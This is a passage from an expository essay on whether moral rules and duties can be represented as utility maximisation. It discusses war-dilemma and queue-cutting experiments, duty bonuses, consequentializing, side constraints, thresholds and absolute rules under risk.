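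Seventy-one percent of participants chose an intermediate number at least once. When a compromise was available, these people chose it 58% of the time, and 85% of them compromised at least three times in a round, which is too often to be stray clicks. Another 367 people, or 21%, gave the same extreme answer in all 42 cases.

Participants also thought it right to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a utility function to the average answers. With one parameter rounded, it is

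v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s),

where c is the number of civilians spared, s is the number of soldiers saved, and α is the weight on civilians. When neither group wanted the war, α was 0.61. For the case described above, the function has its maximum where country A spares about 2 million civilians and saves 2.9 million soldiers, 49% of those at risk. If each civilian death saved three soldiers instead of one and a half, the best choice would save 66% of them.

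The weight on civilians fell to 0.49 when they had supported the war and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. In the same case, the army should spare about 1.6 million civilians under the first weight and about 2.9 million under the second.

### What consistent compromises show

Average answers can look consistent even if individuals contradict themselves, so Guzmán and colleagues checked each person's answers with a test from economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Under this test, if someone's choices imply that she ranks one outcome above another, her other choices must not imply the reverse.

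Suppose 9 million soldiers and 3 million civilians are at risk. A participant spares 2 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers, although she could have saved all 9 million soldiers by sparing no civilians. In a second scenario, with 8 million soldiers and 4 million civilians at risk, she saves all 8 million soldiers and spares no civilians, although she could have spared 2 million civilians and saved 4 million soldiers. Assume she thinks that saving more lives is better. Her first choice then implies that she prefers sparing 2 million civilians and saving 3 million soldiers to saving 9 million soldiers, and therefore also to saving 8 million. Her second choice implies that she prefers saving 8 million soldiers to sparing 2 million civilians and saving 4 million soldiers, and therefore also to sparing 2 million civilians and saving 3 million soldiers. No ranking of the outcomes fits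 both choices.

A participant could make up to 152 such violations in a round, and random answers produce a median of 61. When neither group wanted the war, 71% of participants made none. Even among those who compromised, 59% made none and about nine in ten made seven or fewer.

Someone who passes this test chooses as if she maximised a utility function. Like Jill's numbering, the function summarises her choices without describing how she made them. But Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a function that measures how right each outcome is and unconsciously maximises it. They argue that nobody could stay this consistent by conscious reasoning, because they would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons, and that no inflexible rule produces consistent compromises.

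At least one inflexible rule passes the test, however. Suppose someone always spares half of the civilians at risk, and so saves half of the soldiers, without comparing results or remembering her earlier answers. If C civilians and S soldiers are at risk, sparing c civilians saves S(1 − c/C) soldiers, and the product of civilians spared and soldiers saved is largest when c is half of C. She therefore makes the same choices as someone who maximises that product, and apart from rounding she passes the test perfectly.

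This rule doesn't fit the average participant, who responded to the rate of exchange. A rough habit of sacrificing more civilians when each death saves more soldiers would fit better, and it might pass the test nearly as well. Guzmán and colleagues tried to exclude such explanations by simulating people who respond to the stakes without maximising anything. But they drew each of a simulated person's 21 answers from a randomly chosen participant. The simulated people made a median of 45 violations, as one would expect when combining answers from 21 strangers, even if each stranger followed a simple habit.

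The results are good evidence that most people trade off civilians' lives against soldiers' lives in a stable way, but they give little evidence of how people do it. The war was also imaginary, and what people feel is right may differ from what they would order in a real one.

### Cutting in line

Queues have a simple rule, which is that whoever arrives first gets served first. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people about 25 reasons for breaking it in a deli, at an airport security check or outside a bathroom. In the deli, one customer has dropped his spoon and needs another, a diabetic urgently needs sugar, and someone else just wants a second soda. At the airport, one traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes and another's in three hours.

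The researchers kept the answers of 301 participants. Each participant considered one of the three locations and said whether cutting in line was acceptable in each case there. They also estimated how much better or worse off cutting in would make the person doing it, various people in the line, and everyone in line combined. Finally, they estimated how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in.

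People's acceptance of cutting in line varied by degrees from case to case. A flat rule against cutting in would have made it uniformly low. The researchers also considered a subtler rule, which lets people skip the line if they don't want the main thing it is for, such as someone at a deli who only needs a new spoon. That rule would divide the cases into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but the answers didn't divide that way.

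The best predictor of participants' judgments was how bad they thought it would be if everyone did the same. The worse they thought that would be, the less acceptable they found the act. Their estimates of the harm to people in line also predicted their judgments, but their estimates of the benefit to the person cutting in did not. This is surprising, because the diabetic's need seems the obvious reason to let him through. Judgments at the airport also differed from those at the deli and the bathroom. Awad and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge from the setting alone.

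These percentages have the same weakness as Gneezy's. Each participant answered yes or no, so if 60% accept a case, perhaps 60% of people follow one rule and 40% follow another. The correlations might also arise because people who already disapprove of an act give gloomier estimates of its effects. Asking for the estimates before or after the judgments made no difference to the judgments, but that doesn't settle which shaped the other.

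### When rules conflict, run out or need changing

There are also arguments, independent of the experimental results, that a list of rules can't be the whole of anyone's morality. If two rules conflict, the set O of actions that a moral code allows may be empty. Guzmán and colleagues describe a forager who has caught too few fish to feed his children and his sick brother. His neighbour has plenty but gives him less than he asked for. It would be wrong to steal from her and wrong to neglect his brother, but he must do one or the other.

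A defender of rules can reply that prohibitions alone never conflict in this way, because a person who does nothing breaks none of them. But most people also recognise duties to act, such as keeping promises and caring for relatives. The defender could then rank the rules so that the higher one always wins. However, no fixed ranking of "keep promises" and "help people in need" fits someone who would keep Ruth's promise rather than help at the food bank, but would break it to help with the flood rescue. The ranking has to depend on how much is at stake, so the rules need thresholds, which have their own problems.

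In other cases, O contains too many actions. Suppose a rule requires you to give $5 to children in a crisis. Buying chocolate bars satisfies this rule as well as buying mosquito nets does, so the reason to choose the nets must come from something besides the rule.

A defender of fixed rules can always add more rules and exceptions. A list could allow cutting in line for a spoon or tap water but not for a soda, and grow until it matched all 25 of Awad and colleagues' cases, but it wouldn't predict anything about the next case. People can usually judge a new case without a longer list. For example, Awad and colleagues note that taking coffee grounds from a colleague's desk may be fine if you know that the colleague would agree and will probably want some of yours one day. An explanation based on what both people would accept covers this exception and many others that nobody has written down.

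People also change their rules. According to Guzmán and colleagues, outrage at the bombing of civilians in the Second World War led to a revision of the Geneva agreements, which now prohibit deliberate or indiscriminate attacks on civilians. The people who were outraged must have judged the old rules by something other than those rules. A code can include a procedure for amending itself, as constitutions do, but the procedure only settles who may change the rules and how, and its users still need a reason to prefer one change to another.

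These arguments don't prove that the missing part is maximisation. A deontologist can say it is judgment, which weighs duties case by case without turning them into numbers. But if a person's judgments are as consistent as most of those in the war dilemma, some numerical score will reproduce them, even if she never uses one.

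## Can one utility function include duties as well as outcomes?

The simplest way to score choices for someone who cares about duties is to add points for fulfilling them. Suppose Ruth's friend would gain 10 units if she kept a promise, and Ruth adds 50 points for keeping her word. Keeping the promise then scores 60, so she keeps it if breaking it would give strangers 12 units and breaks it if they would gain 1,000.

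The 50 points mean that Ruth will let other people go without up to 50 units of benefit to keep her word. They needn't stand for pleasure, and she may be in a bad mood while she carries boxes all Saturday. The economist Alan Isaac (1997) defends scores of this kind in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*. He suggests returning to an older sense of "utility", in which utility measures how well something fulfils a person's preferences, including moral ones, rather than how satisfied she feels.

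Other duties can have points too. If Ruth can get out of the promise only by pretending to be ill, and lying subtracts 30 points, she will keep the promise unless the strangers' benefit exceeds 90. A person can also use points to resolve conflicts in which strict rules forbid every option. The forager who must either steal fish or neglect his sick brother can choose the option whose negative score is closer to zero.

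This describes someone who weighs her promise afresh each time. Isaac calls such conduct "weakly rule-governed". Conduct is "strongly rule-governed" if a rule influences it whether or not the situation gives any reason to follow the rule, as when shoppers stick to rigid budget categories or firms add a standard markup to their costs. A duty bonus naturally describes weakly rule-governed conduct. It can also match strongly rule-governed conduct if the rule happens to produce consistent choices, but then it misdescribes how the person decides.

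### Duty first, results second

A lexicographic order ranks actions by duty first and uses results only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letters and uses the second letters only when the first are the same. If Ruth ranks actions this way, she keeps her promise whether breaking it would produce 12 units, 1,000 or more. Results still determine how she keeps it. If borrowing a van would give her friend 14 units and carrying boxes on foot would give 10, she borrows the van. The strict rule-follower in Chen and Schonger's donation model ranks options the same way.

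A large enough bonus can sometimes have the same effect. If benefits range from zero to a million units, a bonus of 1,000,001 ranks every act that keeps the promise above every act that breaks it. But suppose a person can be more or less truthful on a continuous scale, and always prefers more truthfulness to any improvement in results. No utility function can represent her ranking. At each degree of truthfulness, the function would have to give a result worth 1 a higher number than a result worth 0, leaving a gap between them. Gaps for different degrees can't overlap, because every number at a higher degree must exceed every number at a lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as degrees of truthfulness, but a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions.

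Uncertainty is a bigger problem in practice. Suppose Ruth could deliver urgent medicine worth 1,000 points on the way to her friend's house, but the detour adds a one-in-a-million chance that she won't arrive. With a bonus of 50 for keeping her promise, the added risk lowers her expected total by a millionth of 60 points, so she takes the detour. If she instead compares her chances of keeping her promise first, she skips the detour. Two plans almost never carry exactly the same risk of breaking a promise, so she would hardly ever compare results.

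Replacing the order with an infinite penalty doesn't help. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder describes how an absolute ban on lying becomes the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. But a 1% chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a 99% chance of one, so this agent has no reason to prefer the smaller risk of lying. Schroeder notes that Martin Peterson has argued for using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes.

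Isaac doubts that people rank rules ahead of everything else, and the experiments can't settle the question. Some of Hilbig and Thielmann's participants never cheated on a die roll, even for more than €100. A lexicographic ranking, with the rule always first, would explain that, but so would a utility bonus for following the rule, if the bonus outweighed the largest sum on offer.

People may also treat some duties as constraints and others as preferences. White (2011), in *Returning Dignity to Economics*, proposes this for Kant's ethics. Kant's "perfect" duties, such as not lying, allow no exceptions, and White treats them as constraints. "Imperfect" duties, such as helping others, leave some choice about when and how much to do, so White puts them among a person's preferences, where she can trade them off against other things she wants.

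### The second-largest piece of cake

So far, an act has had the same score whatever else the person could have done instead. But whether an act is polite can depend on the alternatives. Isaac repeats an example from the economist Amartya Sen about a guest who always takes the second-largest piece of cake, because it is rude to take the largest. Offered pieces of 100, 80 and 60 grams, she takes the 80. If somebody else has already taken the 100, she takes the 60. The first choice implies that she prefers 80 grams to 60, and the second implies the opposite. No fixed set of scores for the pieces fits both choices, although she has a clear aim, to eat as much cake as she politely can.

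Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, considers people who restrict their own choices in this way. A person faces a menu S, and her own rule leaves open a set of options K(S). She chooses the best option in K(S) according to her real preferences. We can always construct an "as-if" preference that leads to the same choice from the whole of S by keeping her real ranking of the options in K(S) and placing everything else on the menu below them.

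On the first plate, the guest's as-if scores could be 80 for the 80-gram piece, 60 for the 60-gram piece and 0 for the 100-gram piece. On the second plate, the 80-gram piece gets 0 and the 60-gram piece gets 60. Each menu therefore has an as-if preference, but that preference may have to change from one menu to the next. A single ranking works for every menu if the rule excludes the same options whatever else is available, as a rule against stealing does.

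An as-if preference reproduces what someone chooses but may misrepresent what she wants. The guest's as-if preference ranks the largest piece last, as though she disliked it, but she would be delighted if the host put it on her plate. Sen calls this "process significance", meaning that preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. A function that scores only who eats what gives the same score whether she takes the largest piece or the host serves it to her.

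Sen's other reason for paying attention to the act of choosing is that people often have to act before they have finished judging. The forager may not know whether stealing is worse than neglecting his brother, but his brother is hungry now. On Sen's definition he can still maximise without ranking all his options, because he only has to choose one that he does not rank below any other. Sen concludes that maximising can accommodate both concerns, but that economists would have to give up some of the regularities they normally expect in people's choices.

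### One kind of value or two?

In *The Moral Dimension* (1988), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that people pursue at least two separate kinds of value, pleasure and morality, and that neither reduces to the other. Doing one's duty is often tiring or unpleasant, and the feeling of having done it is unlike the satisfaction of getting something one wanted. Etzioni thought that economists who put pleasure and morality into one utility function lose this distinction and hide the conflict between the two. He also described the morality that motivates people as deontological.

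Broome (1992), in *Deontology and Economics*, agreed that people often act from moral motives and that economics should recognise this. But he expected it to change economics less than Etzioni did, and he questioned how much of the morality that motivates people is deontological. A convinced utilitarian who gives away half her salary also acts from a moral motive, so evidence that moral motives matter doesn't by itself show that people follow duties.

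Isaac replies to Etzioni that two utilities have to be combined into one before we can use the theory to predict anything. Suppose Ruth has one score for benefit and another for duty. Helping her friend scores higher on duty, and the flood rescue scores higher on benefit. We can't tell what she will do until we know how she resolves the conflict. If she resolves it consistently, her choices give a single ranking, and we can describe her as maximising a score that contains both. Etzioni wrote that "people seek a balance between their moral commitments and their pleasures", and accepted that they are less likely to honour a commitment when they must give up a lot to do so, which sounds like a trade-off. Isaac also points out that selfish and moral desires remain different when a single score includes both, just as they remain different when one person has both.

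Etzioni argues more persuasively that people may not resolve the conflict consistently. He thought that moral rules often clash with one another, and that a conflict between morality and self-interest can leave a person less able to pursue either. If so, no single score would fit their choices. Isaac accepts this possibility but treats it as an empirical question, and adds that any rival theory would also have to explain what conflicted people do. The war dilemma is some evidence against Etzioni, since most participants chose consistently, but they answered in one sitting and their answers had no consequences for them.

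According to Isaac, Broome held that people who don't reconcile their moral commitments with their self-interest "are not acting on any rational principles at all". Isaac disagrees, because someone may have a well-thought-out ethical theory and know exactly how to pursue her own interests, lacking only a principle for choosing between them.

### Restating any moral theory as a ranking of outcomes

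Some moral philosophers go further than adding a bonus for promises. They claim that we can restate any plausible moral theory as an instruction to bring about the highest-ranked outcome, and they call this consequentialising. Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) does this by ranking outcomes according to whatever is relevant to whether an act is right in the original theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies this to the Ten Commandments, ranking an outcome in which you break a commandment below one in which you break none. This works only if "outcome" covers everything that would be true if you did the act, including the fact that you did it.

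Ranking broken promises as bad outcomes is not enough to capture the duty to keep a promise. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If every broken promise counts the same, Abe should break his, because one broken promise is better than two, but most people think he shouldn't.

The same thing happens with killing. Suppose gangsters will murder five strangers unless you murder a sixth. If a death costs 1 point, killing scores −1 and refusing scores −5. Adding a penalty of 10 for each murder, whoever commits it, makes the scores −11 and −55, so the case for killing has become stronger. The ranking forbids the killing only if the penalty applies to your own murders alone. Killing then scores −11 and refusing −5. A bystander who applies the penalty to her own murders scores the same two outcomes −1 and −5, and hopes that you will do it. Philosophers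 call such a ranking agent-relative, because it depends on whose it is. (The penalty of 10 also creates a threshold, since you would kill one person to save twelve.)

Ruth's 50 points were already agent-relative, because she gets them only for keeping her own promise. In *Structures of normative theories*, Dreier (1993) thinks the important contrast is between agent-neutral theories, which give everyone the same aims, and agent-relative theories, which give each agent aims of her own. He thinks people make serious logical errors when they treat this as the contrast between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

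Sometimes the ranking also has to depend on time. Someone who won't tell one lie today, even to avoid telling five next week, must rank telling one today as worse than telling five later. Schroeder says that a non-consequentialist may reasonably find this hard to believe as a claim about value. A psychologist can still use the ranking, because it only has to match what the person does.

Portmore makes his claim about "any remotely plausible nonconsequentialist theory", in a passage that *Going Algorithmic* quotes. The qualification matters because Campbell Brown has argued that some theories can't be restated. On some views, a person can face a dilemma in which everything she could do is wrong. But in an ordinary ranking of a few outcomes, at least one has nothing above it, so at least one act is right. Peterson suggests a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A. No utility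 function can represent that, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas aren't plausible. The problem is smaller for a theory of behaviour, because the forager will do one thing or the other and a score can predict which, although it can't represent his belief that both are wrong.

### Same acts, different reasons

Dreier later concluded that a moral theory and its consequentialised version are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Schroeder replied that the two may count the same acts as right but differ on why they are right. We could also go the other way and restate utilitarianism as a Kantian theory by stipulating that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness.

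Schroeder's main example is a theory from Robert Nozick, in which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice one human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can weigh one creature's gain against another's loss. The restriction on sacrificing people only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Because the two parts work so differently, Schroeder thinks it natural to say that only the first concerns how good an outcome is.

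Merging the duty and outcome scores into one also loses information. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many deontologists would say that this is wrong, even though it has a better result than asking for consent and accepting a refusal. If a single ranking puts every permitted act above every forbidden one, the doctor's act can rank no higher than just below the worst permitted act, next to giving slightly too little to charity. The two acts seem quite different. A psychologist who wanted to predict blame or guilt as well as choices might need both scores.

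Other critics think that consequentialisers have the explanation backwards. Ross argued that we think a broken promise is bad only because it is wrong to break one. If so, its badness can't explain why it is wrong. Christopher Howard objects that in the gangster case the ranking makes your reason for refusing a self-indulgent preference for clean hands, when the proper reason is the value of the person you would kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a duty to respect that person could be what makes it right for you to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill her.

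These are mostly disputes about what justifies an act, so they don't count against using a duty term to predict behaviour. But Schroeder gives an example in which the format influenced practice. Health economists compare treatments by adding up disability-adjusted life years, a measure of healthy life lost. In 1996, Christopher Murray considered adjusting the measure for how health is distributed. He cited considerable evidence that most people care about distribution, but left out the adjustment because the evidence conflicted and the reasons were contentious. Schroeder objects that the simple sum had become the default, and anyone who wanted to count fairness had to win the argument first.

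### Is the act part of the result?

Consequentialisers avoid many problems by including the act in its own outcome. Julian Nida-Rümelin (2005), in *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik* (Decision Theory and Ethics), rejects this defence of outcome-based choice. He imagines a person who can bring about any one of three states of the world with certainty. She likes x best, then y, then z. She can only bring about x by stealing, but she obeys the commandment "thou shalt not steal", so she chooses the action that leads to y.

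A person might prefer x, the outcome of stealing, to y, the outcome of acting honestly, and still prefer to act honestly. Standard decision theory rules this out because it identifies an action with its possible consequences and their probabilities, so preferring x to y means preferring the theft. Nida-Rümelin finds this result unacceptable because he sees nothing irrational about her. Her preferences among actions don't run in a circle, and she can compare any two actions, since she has to do something. He concludes that duties are compatible with maximisation, though not with choosing actions by their outcomes. The person maximises "subjective value", a number that represents her coherent preferences among actions rather than how good their consequences are.

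A consequentialiser would say that she is really choosing between y and x-by-theft, and prefers y. Both accounts describe the same choice, so the dispute doesn't affect our predictions when outcomes are certain.

It can make a difference when they are uncertain. In *Following the Rules* (2008), the philosopher Joseph Heath treats norms as a separate input to choice, alongside beliefs about what will happen and desires for particular results. Norms apply directly to actions. Roughly, an action's total value is

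V(a) = n(a) + Σ p(r | a) · u(r),

where n(a) is how appropriate the action is, u(r) is how much the agent wants result r, and p(r | a) is the probability that the action leads to it. As with the duty term in the donation example, no probability multiplies n(a).

Suppose Ruth's car has an even chance of breaking down on the way to her friend's house, in which case she will help nobody. She could walk to the food bank instead and give strangers 40 units. If her 50 points are for actually helping as she promised, driving to her friend's is worth half of 60, or 30, and she goes to the food bank. If they are for setting out to do what she promised, driving is worth the full 50 plus half of the other 10, or 55, and she gets in the car. The donors whose gifts rose as the chance of having to pay them fell behaved more like Ruth in the second case.

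### A score that fits everything

The most damaging objection to the combined theory is that it is empty. The method of consequentialising starts with a list of right acts and produces a ranking that puts them first, and we could do the same with any list, or with a record of what somebody did last year. If Ruth keeps a promise on Monday and breaks a similar one on Tuesday, we can say that keeping the first was worth 50 points to her and keeping the second 20. Isaac concedes that maximisation alone predicts nothing, and even whether someone's choices are consistent depends on how an observer describes the options. The cake-eater's choices are inconsistent if we describe the pieces by weight but consistent if we describe them by their rank on the plate.

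His remedy is to allow only a few motives, each of which has to explain many kinds of behaviour. For example, people may tip waiters in restaurants they will never visit again because they have a taste for fair exchange. This is a better explanation than a taste for tipping, because we can look for a taste for fair exchange elsewhere, such as when people return favours. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that inventing a taste for each new behaviour is a poor way to explain it.

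A duty term of fixed size also makes predictions. With a bonus of 50, Ruth's switching point is always 50 units above her friend's benefit, so if her friend stands to gain 200 units, she will keep the promise at 240 and break it at 260. If she breaks it at 210, the theory is wrong. Her promise might instead multiply her friend's benefit by six. She would still switch at 60 in the original case, but with 200 units at stake for her friend she wouldn't switch until 1,200.

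The experiments on lying show how such predictions can fail. A fixed cost of lying fits the results for Gibson and colleagues' students, who told the truth less often as honesty became more expensive. It doesn't fit the die-roll studies, in which larger rewards hardly changed the average amount of lying. A cost proportional to the reward fits only the die-roll studies. The settings differ, but a theorist who explains both results by choosing a fixed cost for one experiment and a proportional cost for the other would not have predicted either result.

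## Can rules set limits on what a person maximises?

A duty can also limit which options a person compares. In this theory, the agent first removes every option that breaks one of her rules, then picks the remaining option with the best results. Suppose Ruth has promised to help a friend move house. She could help on foot (worth 10 units), borrow a neighbour's van (14), take the van without asking and have time left to help at the food bank (20), or break her promise and spend the whole day at the food bank (30). Rules against theft and promise-breaking remove the last two options, so she borrows the van without having to decide how many units keeping her promise is worth.

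An agent who maximises within constraints considers results more often than one who puts duty first and uses results only to break ties. A constraint only sorts options into allowed and forbidden, so several options are usually allowed, and the agent chooses among them by their results.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, treat maximising utility as itself a rule, one of three that an ethical machine should follow. It compares only actions that have already passed the other two, which test whether the agent's reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them and whether the action respects other people's autonomy. (This is John Hooker, not the philosopher Brad Hooker.)

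### One breach to prevent five

Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people's rights place limits, which he called side constraints, on what others may do to them. He contrasted these with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims for as few violations as possible. Suppose Abe can prevent two broken promises only by breaking his own. Side constraints forbid this, whereas a utilitarianism of rights favours it. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes the same pattern with injuries and lies, and in each case it seems wrong to commit the one violation. The question of why this is wrong, if violations are so bad, is called the paradox of deontology.

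Someone whose utility function penalises only the murders she commits herself will refuse to kill one person to prevent five murders. The penalty describes her choice but doesn't explain why it is reasonable. One defence is that each person is responsible for her own duties, so Ruth owes her friend the help she promised whether or not other people keep their promises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that there is something narcissistic about keeping your own record clean while the world gets much worse.

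Another defence is that wrongs don't add up. A wrong to Ann and a wrong to Ben are each bad for somebody, but nobody suffers both, so two wrongs are not worse than one. The same encyclopedia points out, however, that this argument would apply to deaths too. A bystander would then have no reason to turn the trolley away from five workers and towards one, and no reason not to turn it away from one worker and towards five.

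The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell presents a newer version of the paradox in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, asking what bystanders should hope for. Suppose five murderers are about to kill five victims, and a man called Protagonist could prevent this only by killing a sixth person. On the view that Chappell calls "robust" deontology, Protagonist must not kill, and the rest of us should hope that he doesn't.

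If he kills the sixth person anyway, we should hope very strongly that his plan works, because the only question left is whether five more people die. Chappell argues that a robust deontologist can't hope for this strongly enough. We can see why by scoring each outcome from a bystander's point of view, subtracting 1 point for one ordinary murder.

| What happens | Bystander's score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
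| Protagonist does nothing and the five die | −5 | Five ordinary murders |
| Protagonist kills one and saves the five | Below −5 | The bystander should prefer that he does nothing |
| Protagonist kills one and fails to save the five | −6 or higher | His motive is no worse than an ordinary murderer's |
| Six people commit ordinary murders | −6 | Six ordinary murders |

The successful rescue scores below −5 and the failed one scores at least −6, so they are less than 1 point apart. But the failed rescue contains five extra murders, so the gap should be much larger than 1 point. Chappell's own proof uses rankings instead of numbers and reaches the same contradiction.

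A deontologist can avoid this problem by adopting what Chappell calls the "quiet" view, on which the constraint applies only to the person facing the choice, and bystanders should hope that he breaks it. Chappell finds it bizarre to believe in a morality that you shouldn't want anyone else to follow. A quiet deontologist can reply that people who break rules for the greater good often misjudge the results, so it still makes sense to encourage everyone to follow the rules. Chappell accepts that this reply is coherent but doubts that it extends to public policy.

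Another way to escape the proof is to deny its assumption that preferences must be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* repeats an example from Frances Kamm in which a similar rule about what you may do fails. You may play golf instead of saving a drowning child at great risk to yourself, and you may save the child instead of keeping an appointment, but you may not play golf instead of keeping the appointment. But this example concerns what a person may do when her own life is at stake, and a bystander in Chappell's case risks nothing.

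A psychologist doesn't have to resolve the paradox, since people can hold inconsistent attitudes. But she could ask one group what Protagonist ought to do and another what they hope he will do. If the first group says he shouldn't kill and the second hopes he won't, most people's constraints are robust, and the next question is how much they care whether the rescue succeeds.

### When the rule gives way

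A constraint without exceptions would stop Ruth from using her boat in the flood. Threshold deontologists such as Michael Moore avoid this by letting a rule give way once the harm of following it passes a threshold. In the simplest version of their theory, the threshold is the same for every rule. In the "sliding scale" version, it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it would take a much smaller disaster to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

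The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina have put thresholds into mathematical form, so that economists who analyse laws can add moral constraints to cost-benefit calculations. In a simple formula of this kind, breaking the rule is permissible only if

B − C > K,

where B is the benefit of breaking the rule, C is the cost and K is the threshold. If K is 0, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If K is infinite, the rule has no exceptions. Suppose K is 100 for Ruth's promise. The food bank gives a net benefit of 12 − 10, or 2, so she keeps her word. The flood rescue gives 990, so she breaks it. For a sliding threshold, K depends on the act, and might be 100 for a promise to help with a move but 5 for a promise to meet for coffee.

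Under this formula, Ruth breaks her promise when B exceeds C + 100, just as she would if she gave herself 100 points for keeping her word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the sliding scale may always permit the same acts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent herself does.

A threshold theory makes different predictions if the rule stops mattering altogether once enough is at stake. Let h be the harm that following the rule would allow, and T the threshold. If h is below T, the agent chooses the best action in O, the set of actions that her rules allow. Otherwise, she chooses the best of all available actions.

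Larry Alexander objects that any value of the threshold T is arbitrary. If a person may torture an innocent man to save 1,000 lives, why not to save 900? He also points out that a threshold gives odd results in cases just below it. Suppose T is 1,000 and a hidden bomb will kill 999 people. The agent may not torture an innocent man to find it. But if she pulls one more person into the danger area, 1,000 lives are at risk, so she may torture the man, find the bomb and save everyone, including the person she endangered.

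Someone who includes duty as a term in a single score has no reason to put an extra person in danger to justify torture. Suppose she scores each death as −1 and torturing an innocent man as −999.5, and 999 people will die unless she tortures him. Leaving things alone scores −999. Putting another person in danger and then torturing the man to save all 1,000 scores −999.5, so she leaves things alone.

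Defenders of thresholds can answer that endangering someone breaks another rule, or that people whom the agent has deliberately endangered don't count towards the threshold T. Either answer rules out endangering more people to reach T, but neither explains why T should be one number rather than another. Defenders can reply that T is vague, like the number of grains needed for a heap. Heaps exist even though we can't say exactly how many grains make one. But the comparison is limited, because little depends on whether 999 grains are a heap, whereas if T is 1,000, the agent lets 999 people die but breaks the rule to save 1,000.

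A threshold can be arbitrary in a theory of behaviour, because a person's threshold is wherever her choices change, even if she cannot justify it. A worse problem for the descriptive theory is that most participants in the war dilemma chose compromises, whereas an agent whose rule against killing civilians stops applying at a threshold T would kill none of them below T and all 4 million above it.

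### Two risks of 4%

So far the agents have known whether they were breaking a rule, but people often can't be sure. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways an absolute rule could deal with this. It could forbid every act that has any chance of breaking it, but that would rule out practically everything, since you may always have made a promise that you have forgotten and are about to break. It could forbid only acts that are certain to break it, but hardly anything is certain, so the rule would almost never apply. Or it could forbid acts whose chance of breaking it is above some cut-off between these extremes.

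The best-known objection to cut-offs comes from *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006). In its example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them dead. Under your moral theory, you should kill someone who is attacking others on purpose, but must never kill someone who endangers them by accident. You don't know whether either skier is acting on purpose.

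Suppose the rule forbids any act with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, and each of two skiers has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The rule allows you to shoot the first skier, and it allows you to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

One reply is that the 5% limit applies to all your actions combined, so if you shoot the first skier you may no longer shoot the second. Huemer applies this to criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is below 1 in 20,000, a thousand times stricter than the 5% limit. After a million convictions at that level of doubt, they will have punished about 50 innocent people, and the chance of having punished at least one is almost 100%. The rule would therefore forbid nearly any criminal justice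 system in a large country. If the limit applies separately to each juror, someone who has already convicted a person with a 4% chance of innocence needs to be about 99% sure next time, while a new juror beside her needs to be only 95% sure.

Another reply is that the limit applies to each person separately. Each skier has only a 4% chance of being killed while innocent, so you may shoot both. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier fighting a just war who can end it in two ways, either of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is 10% per person, the rule forbids shooting the brother but allows destroying the city, because each innocent resident of the ten cities has only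 a 10% chance of being killed.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, replies instead that constraints apply to each choice separately. Shooting the first skier and shooting the second are separate choices, even if you could kill both with one bullet, and if each is permissible, so is doing both. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you face one choice with a 7.84% risk, and the rule forbids shooting. So you may shoot both skiers with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

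Tarsney uses a chain of examples to argue that anyone who believes in absolute rules has to accept something about as strange. Suppose a person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent stranger to save ten people. Then a thousand people may each do so, although at least one stranger will almost certainly die. If so, it is hard to see why one person may not take the risk a thousand times in her life, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing one button that does the same thing. It is also hard to see why she may press a button that will kill ten strangers on average but not one that will kill exactly ten. She would then be knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which the absolute rule was supposed to forbid.

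A cut-off also needs a justification. Tarsney derives one from stochastic dominance, the principle behind Chen and Schonger's theorem. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help Petunia paint her house. The game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5, but keeping a promise is better than any such pleasure and breaking one is worse than any loss. If the chance that you promised is 50%, painting gives you a 50% chance of the best result and otherwise 5, while the game gives you a 50% chance of 20 and otherwise the worst result. Painting dominates, so you should paint. If the chance that you promised is 49%, neither option dominates, because the game has a 51% chance of giving you at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance, but only painting can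 give you the best result.

This cut-off isn't arbitrary, but it is far too lax for serious wrongs. A judge shouldn't convict a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats the cut-off as a minimum to which a deontologist can add stricter principles, and concedes that it doesn't distinguish a white lie from a killing.

### Giving a duty a weight
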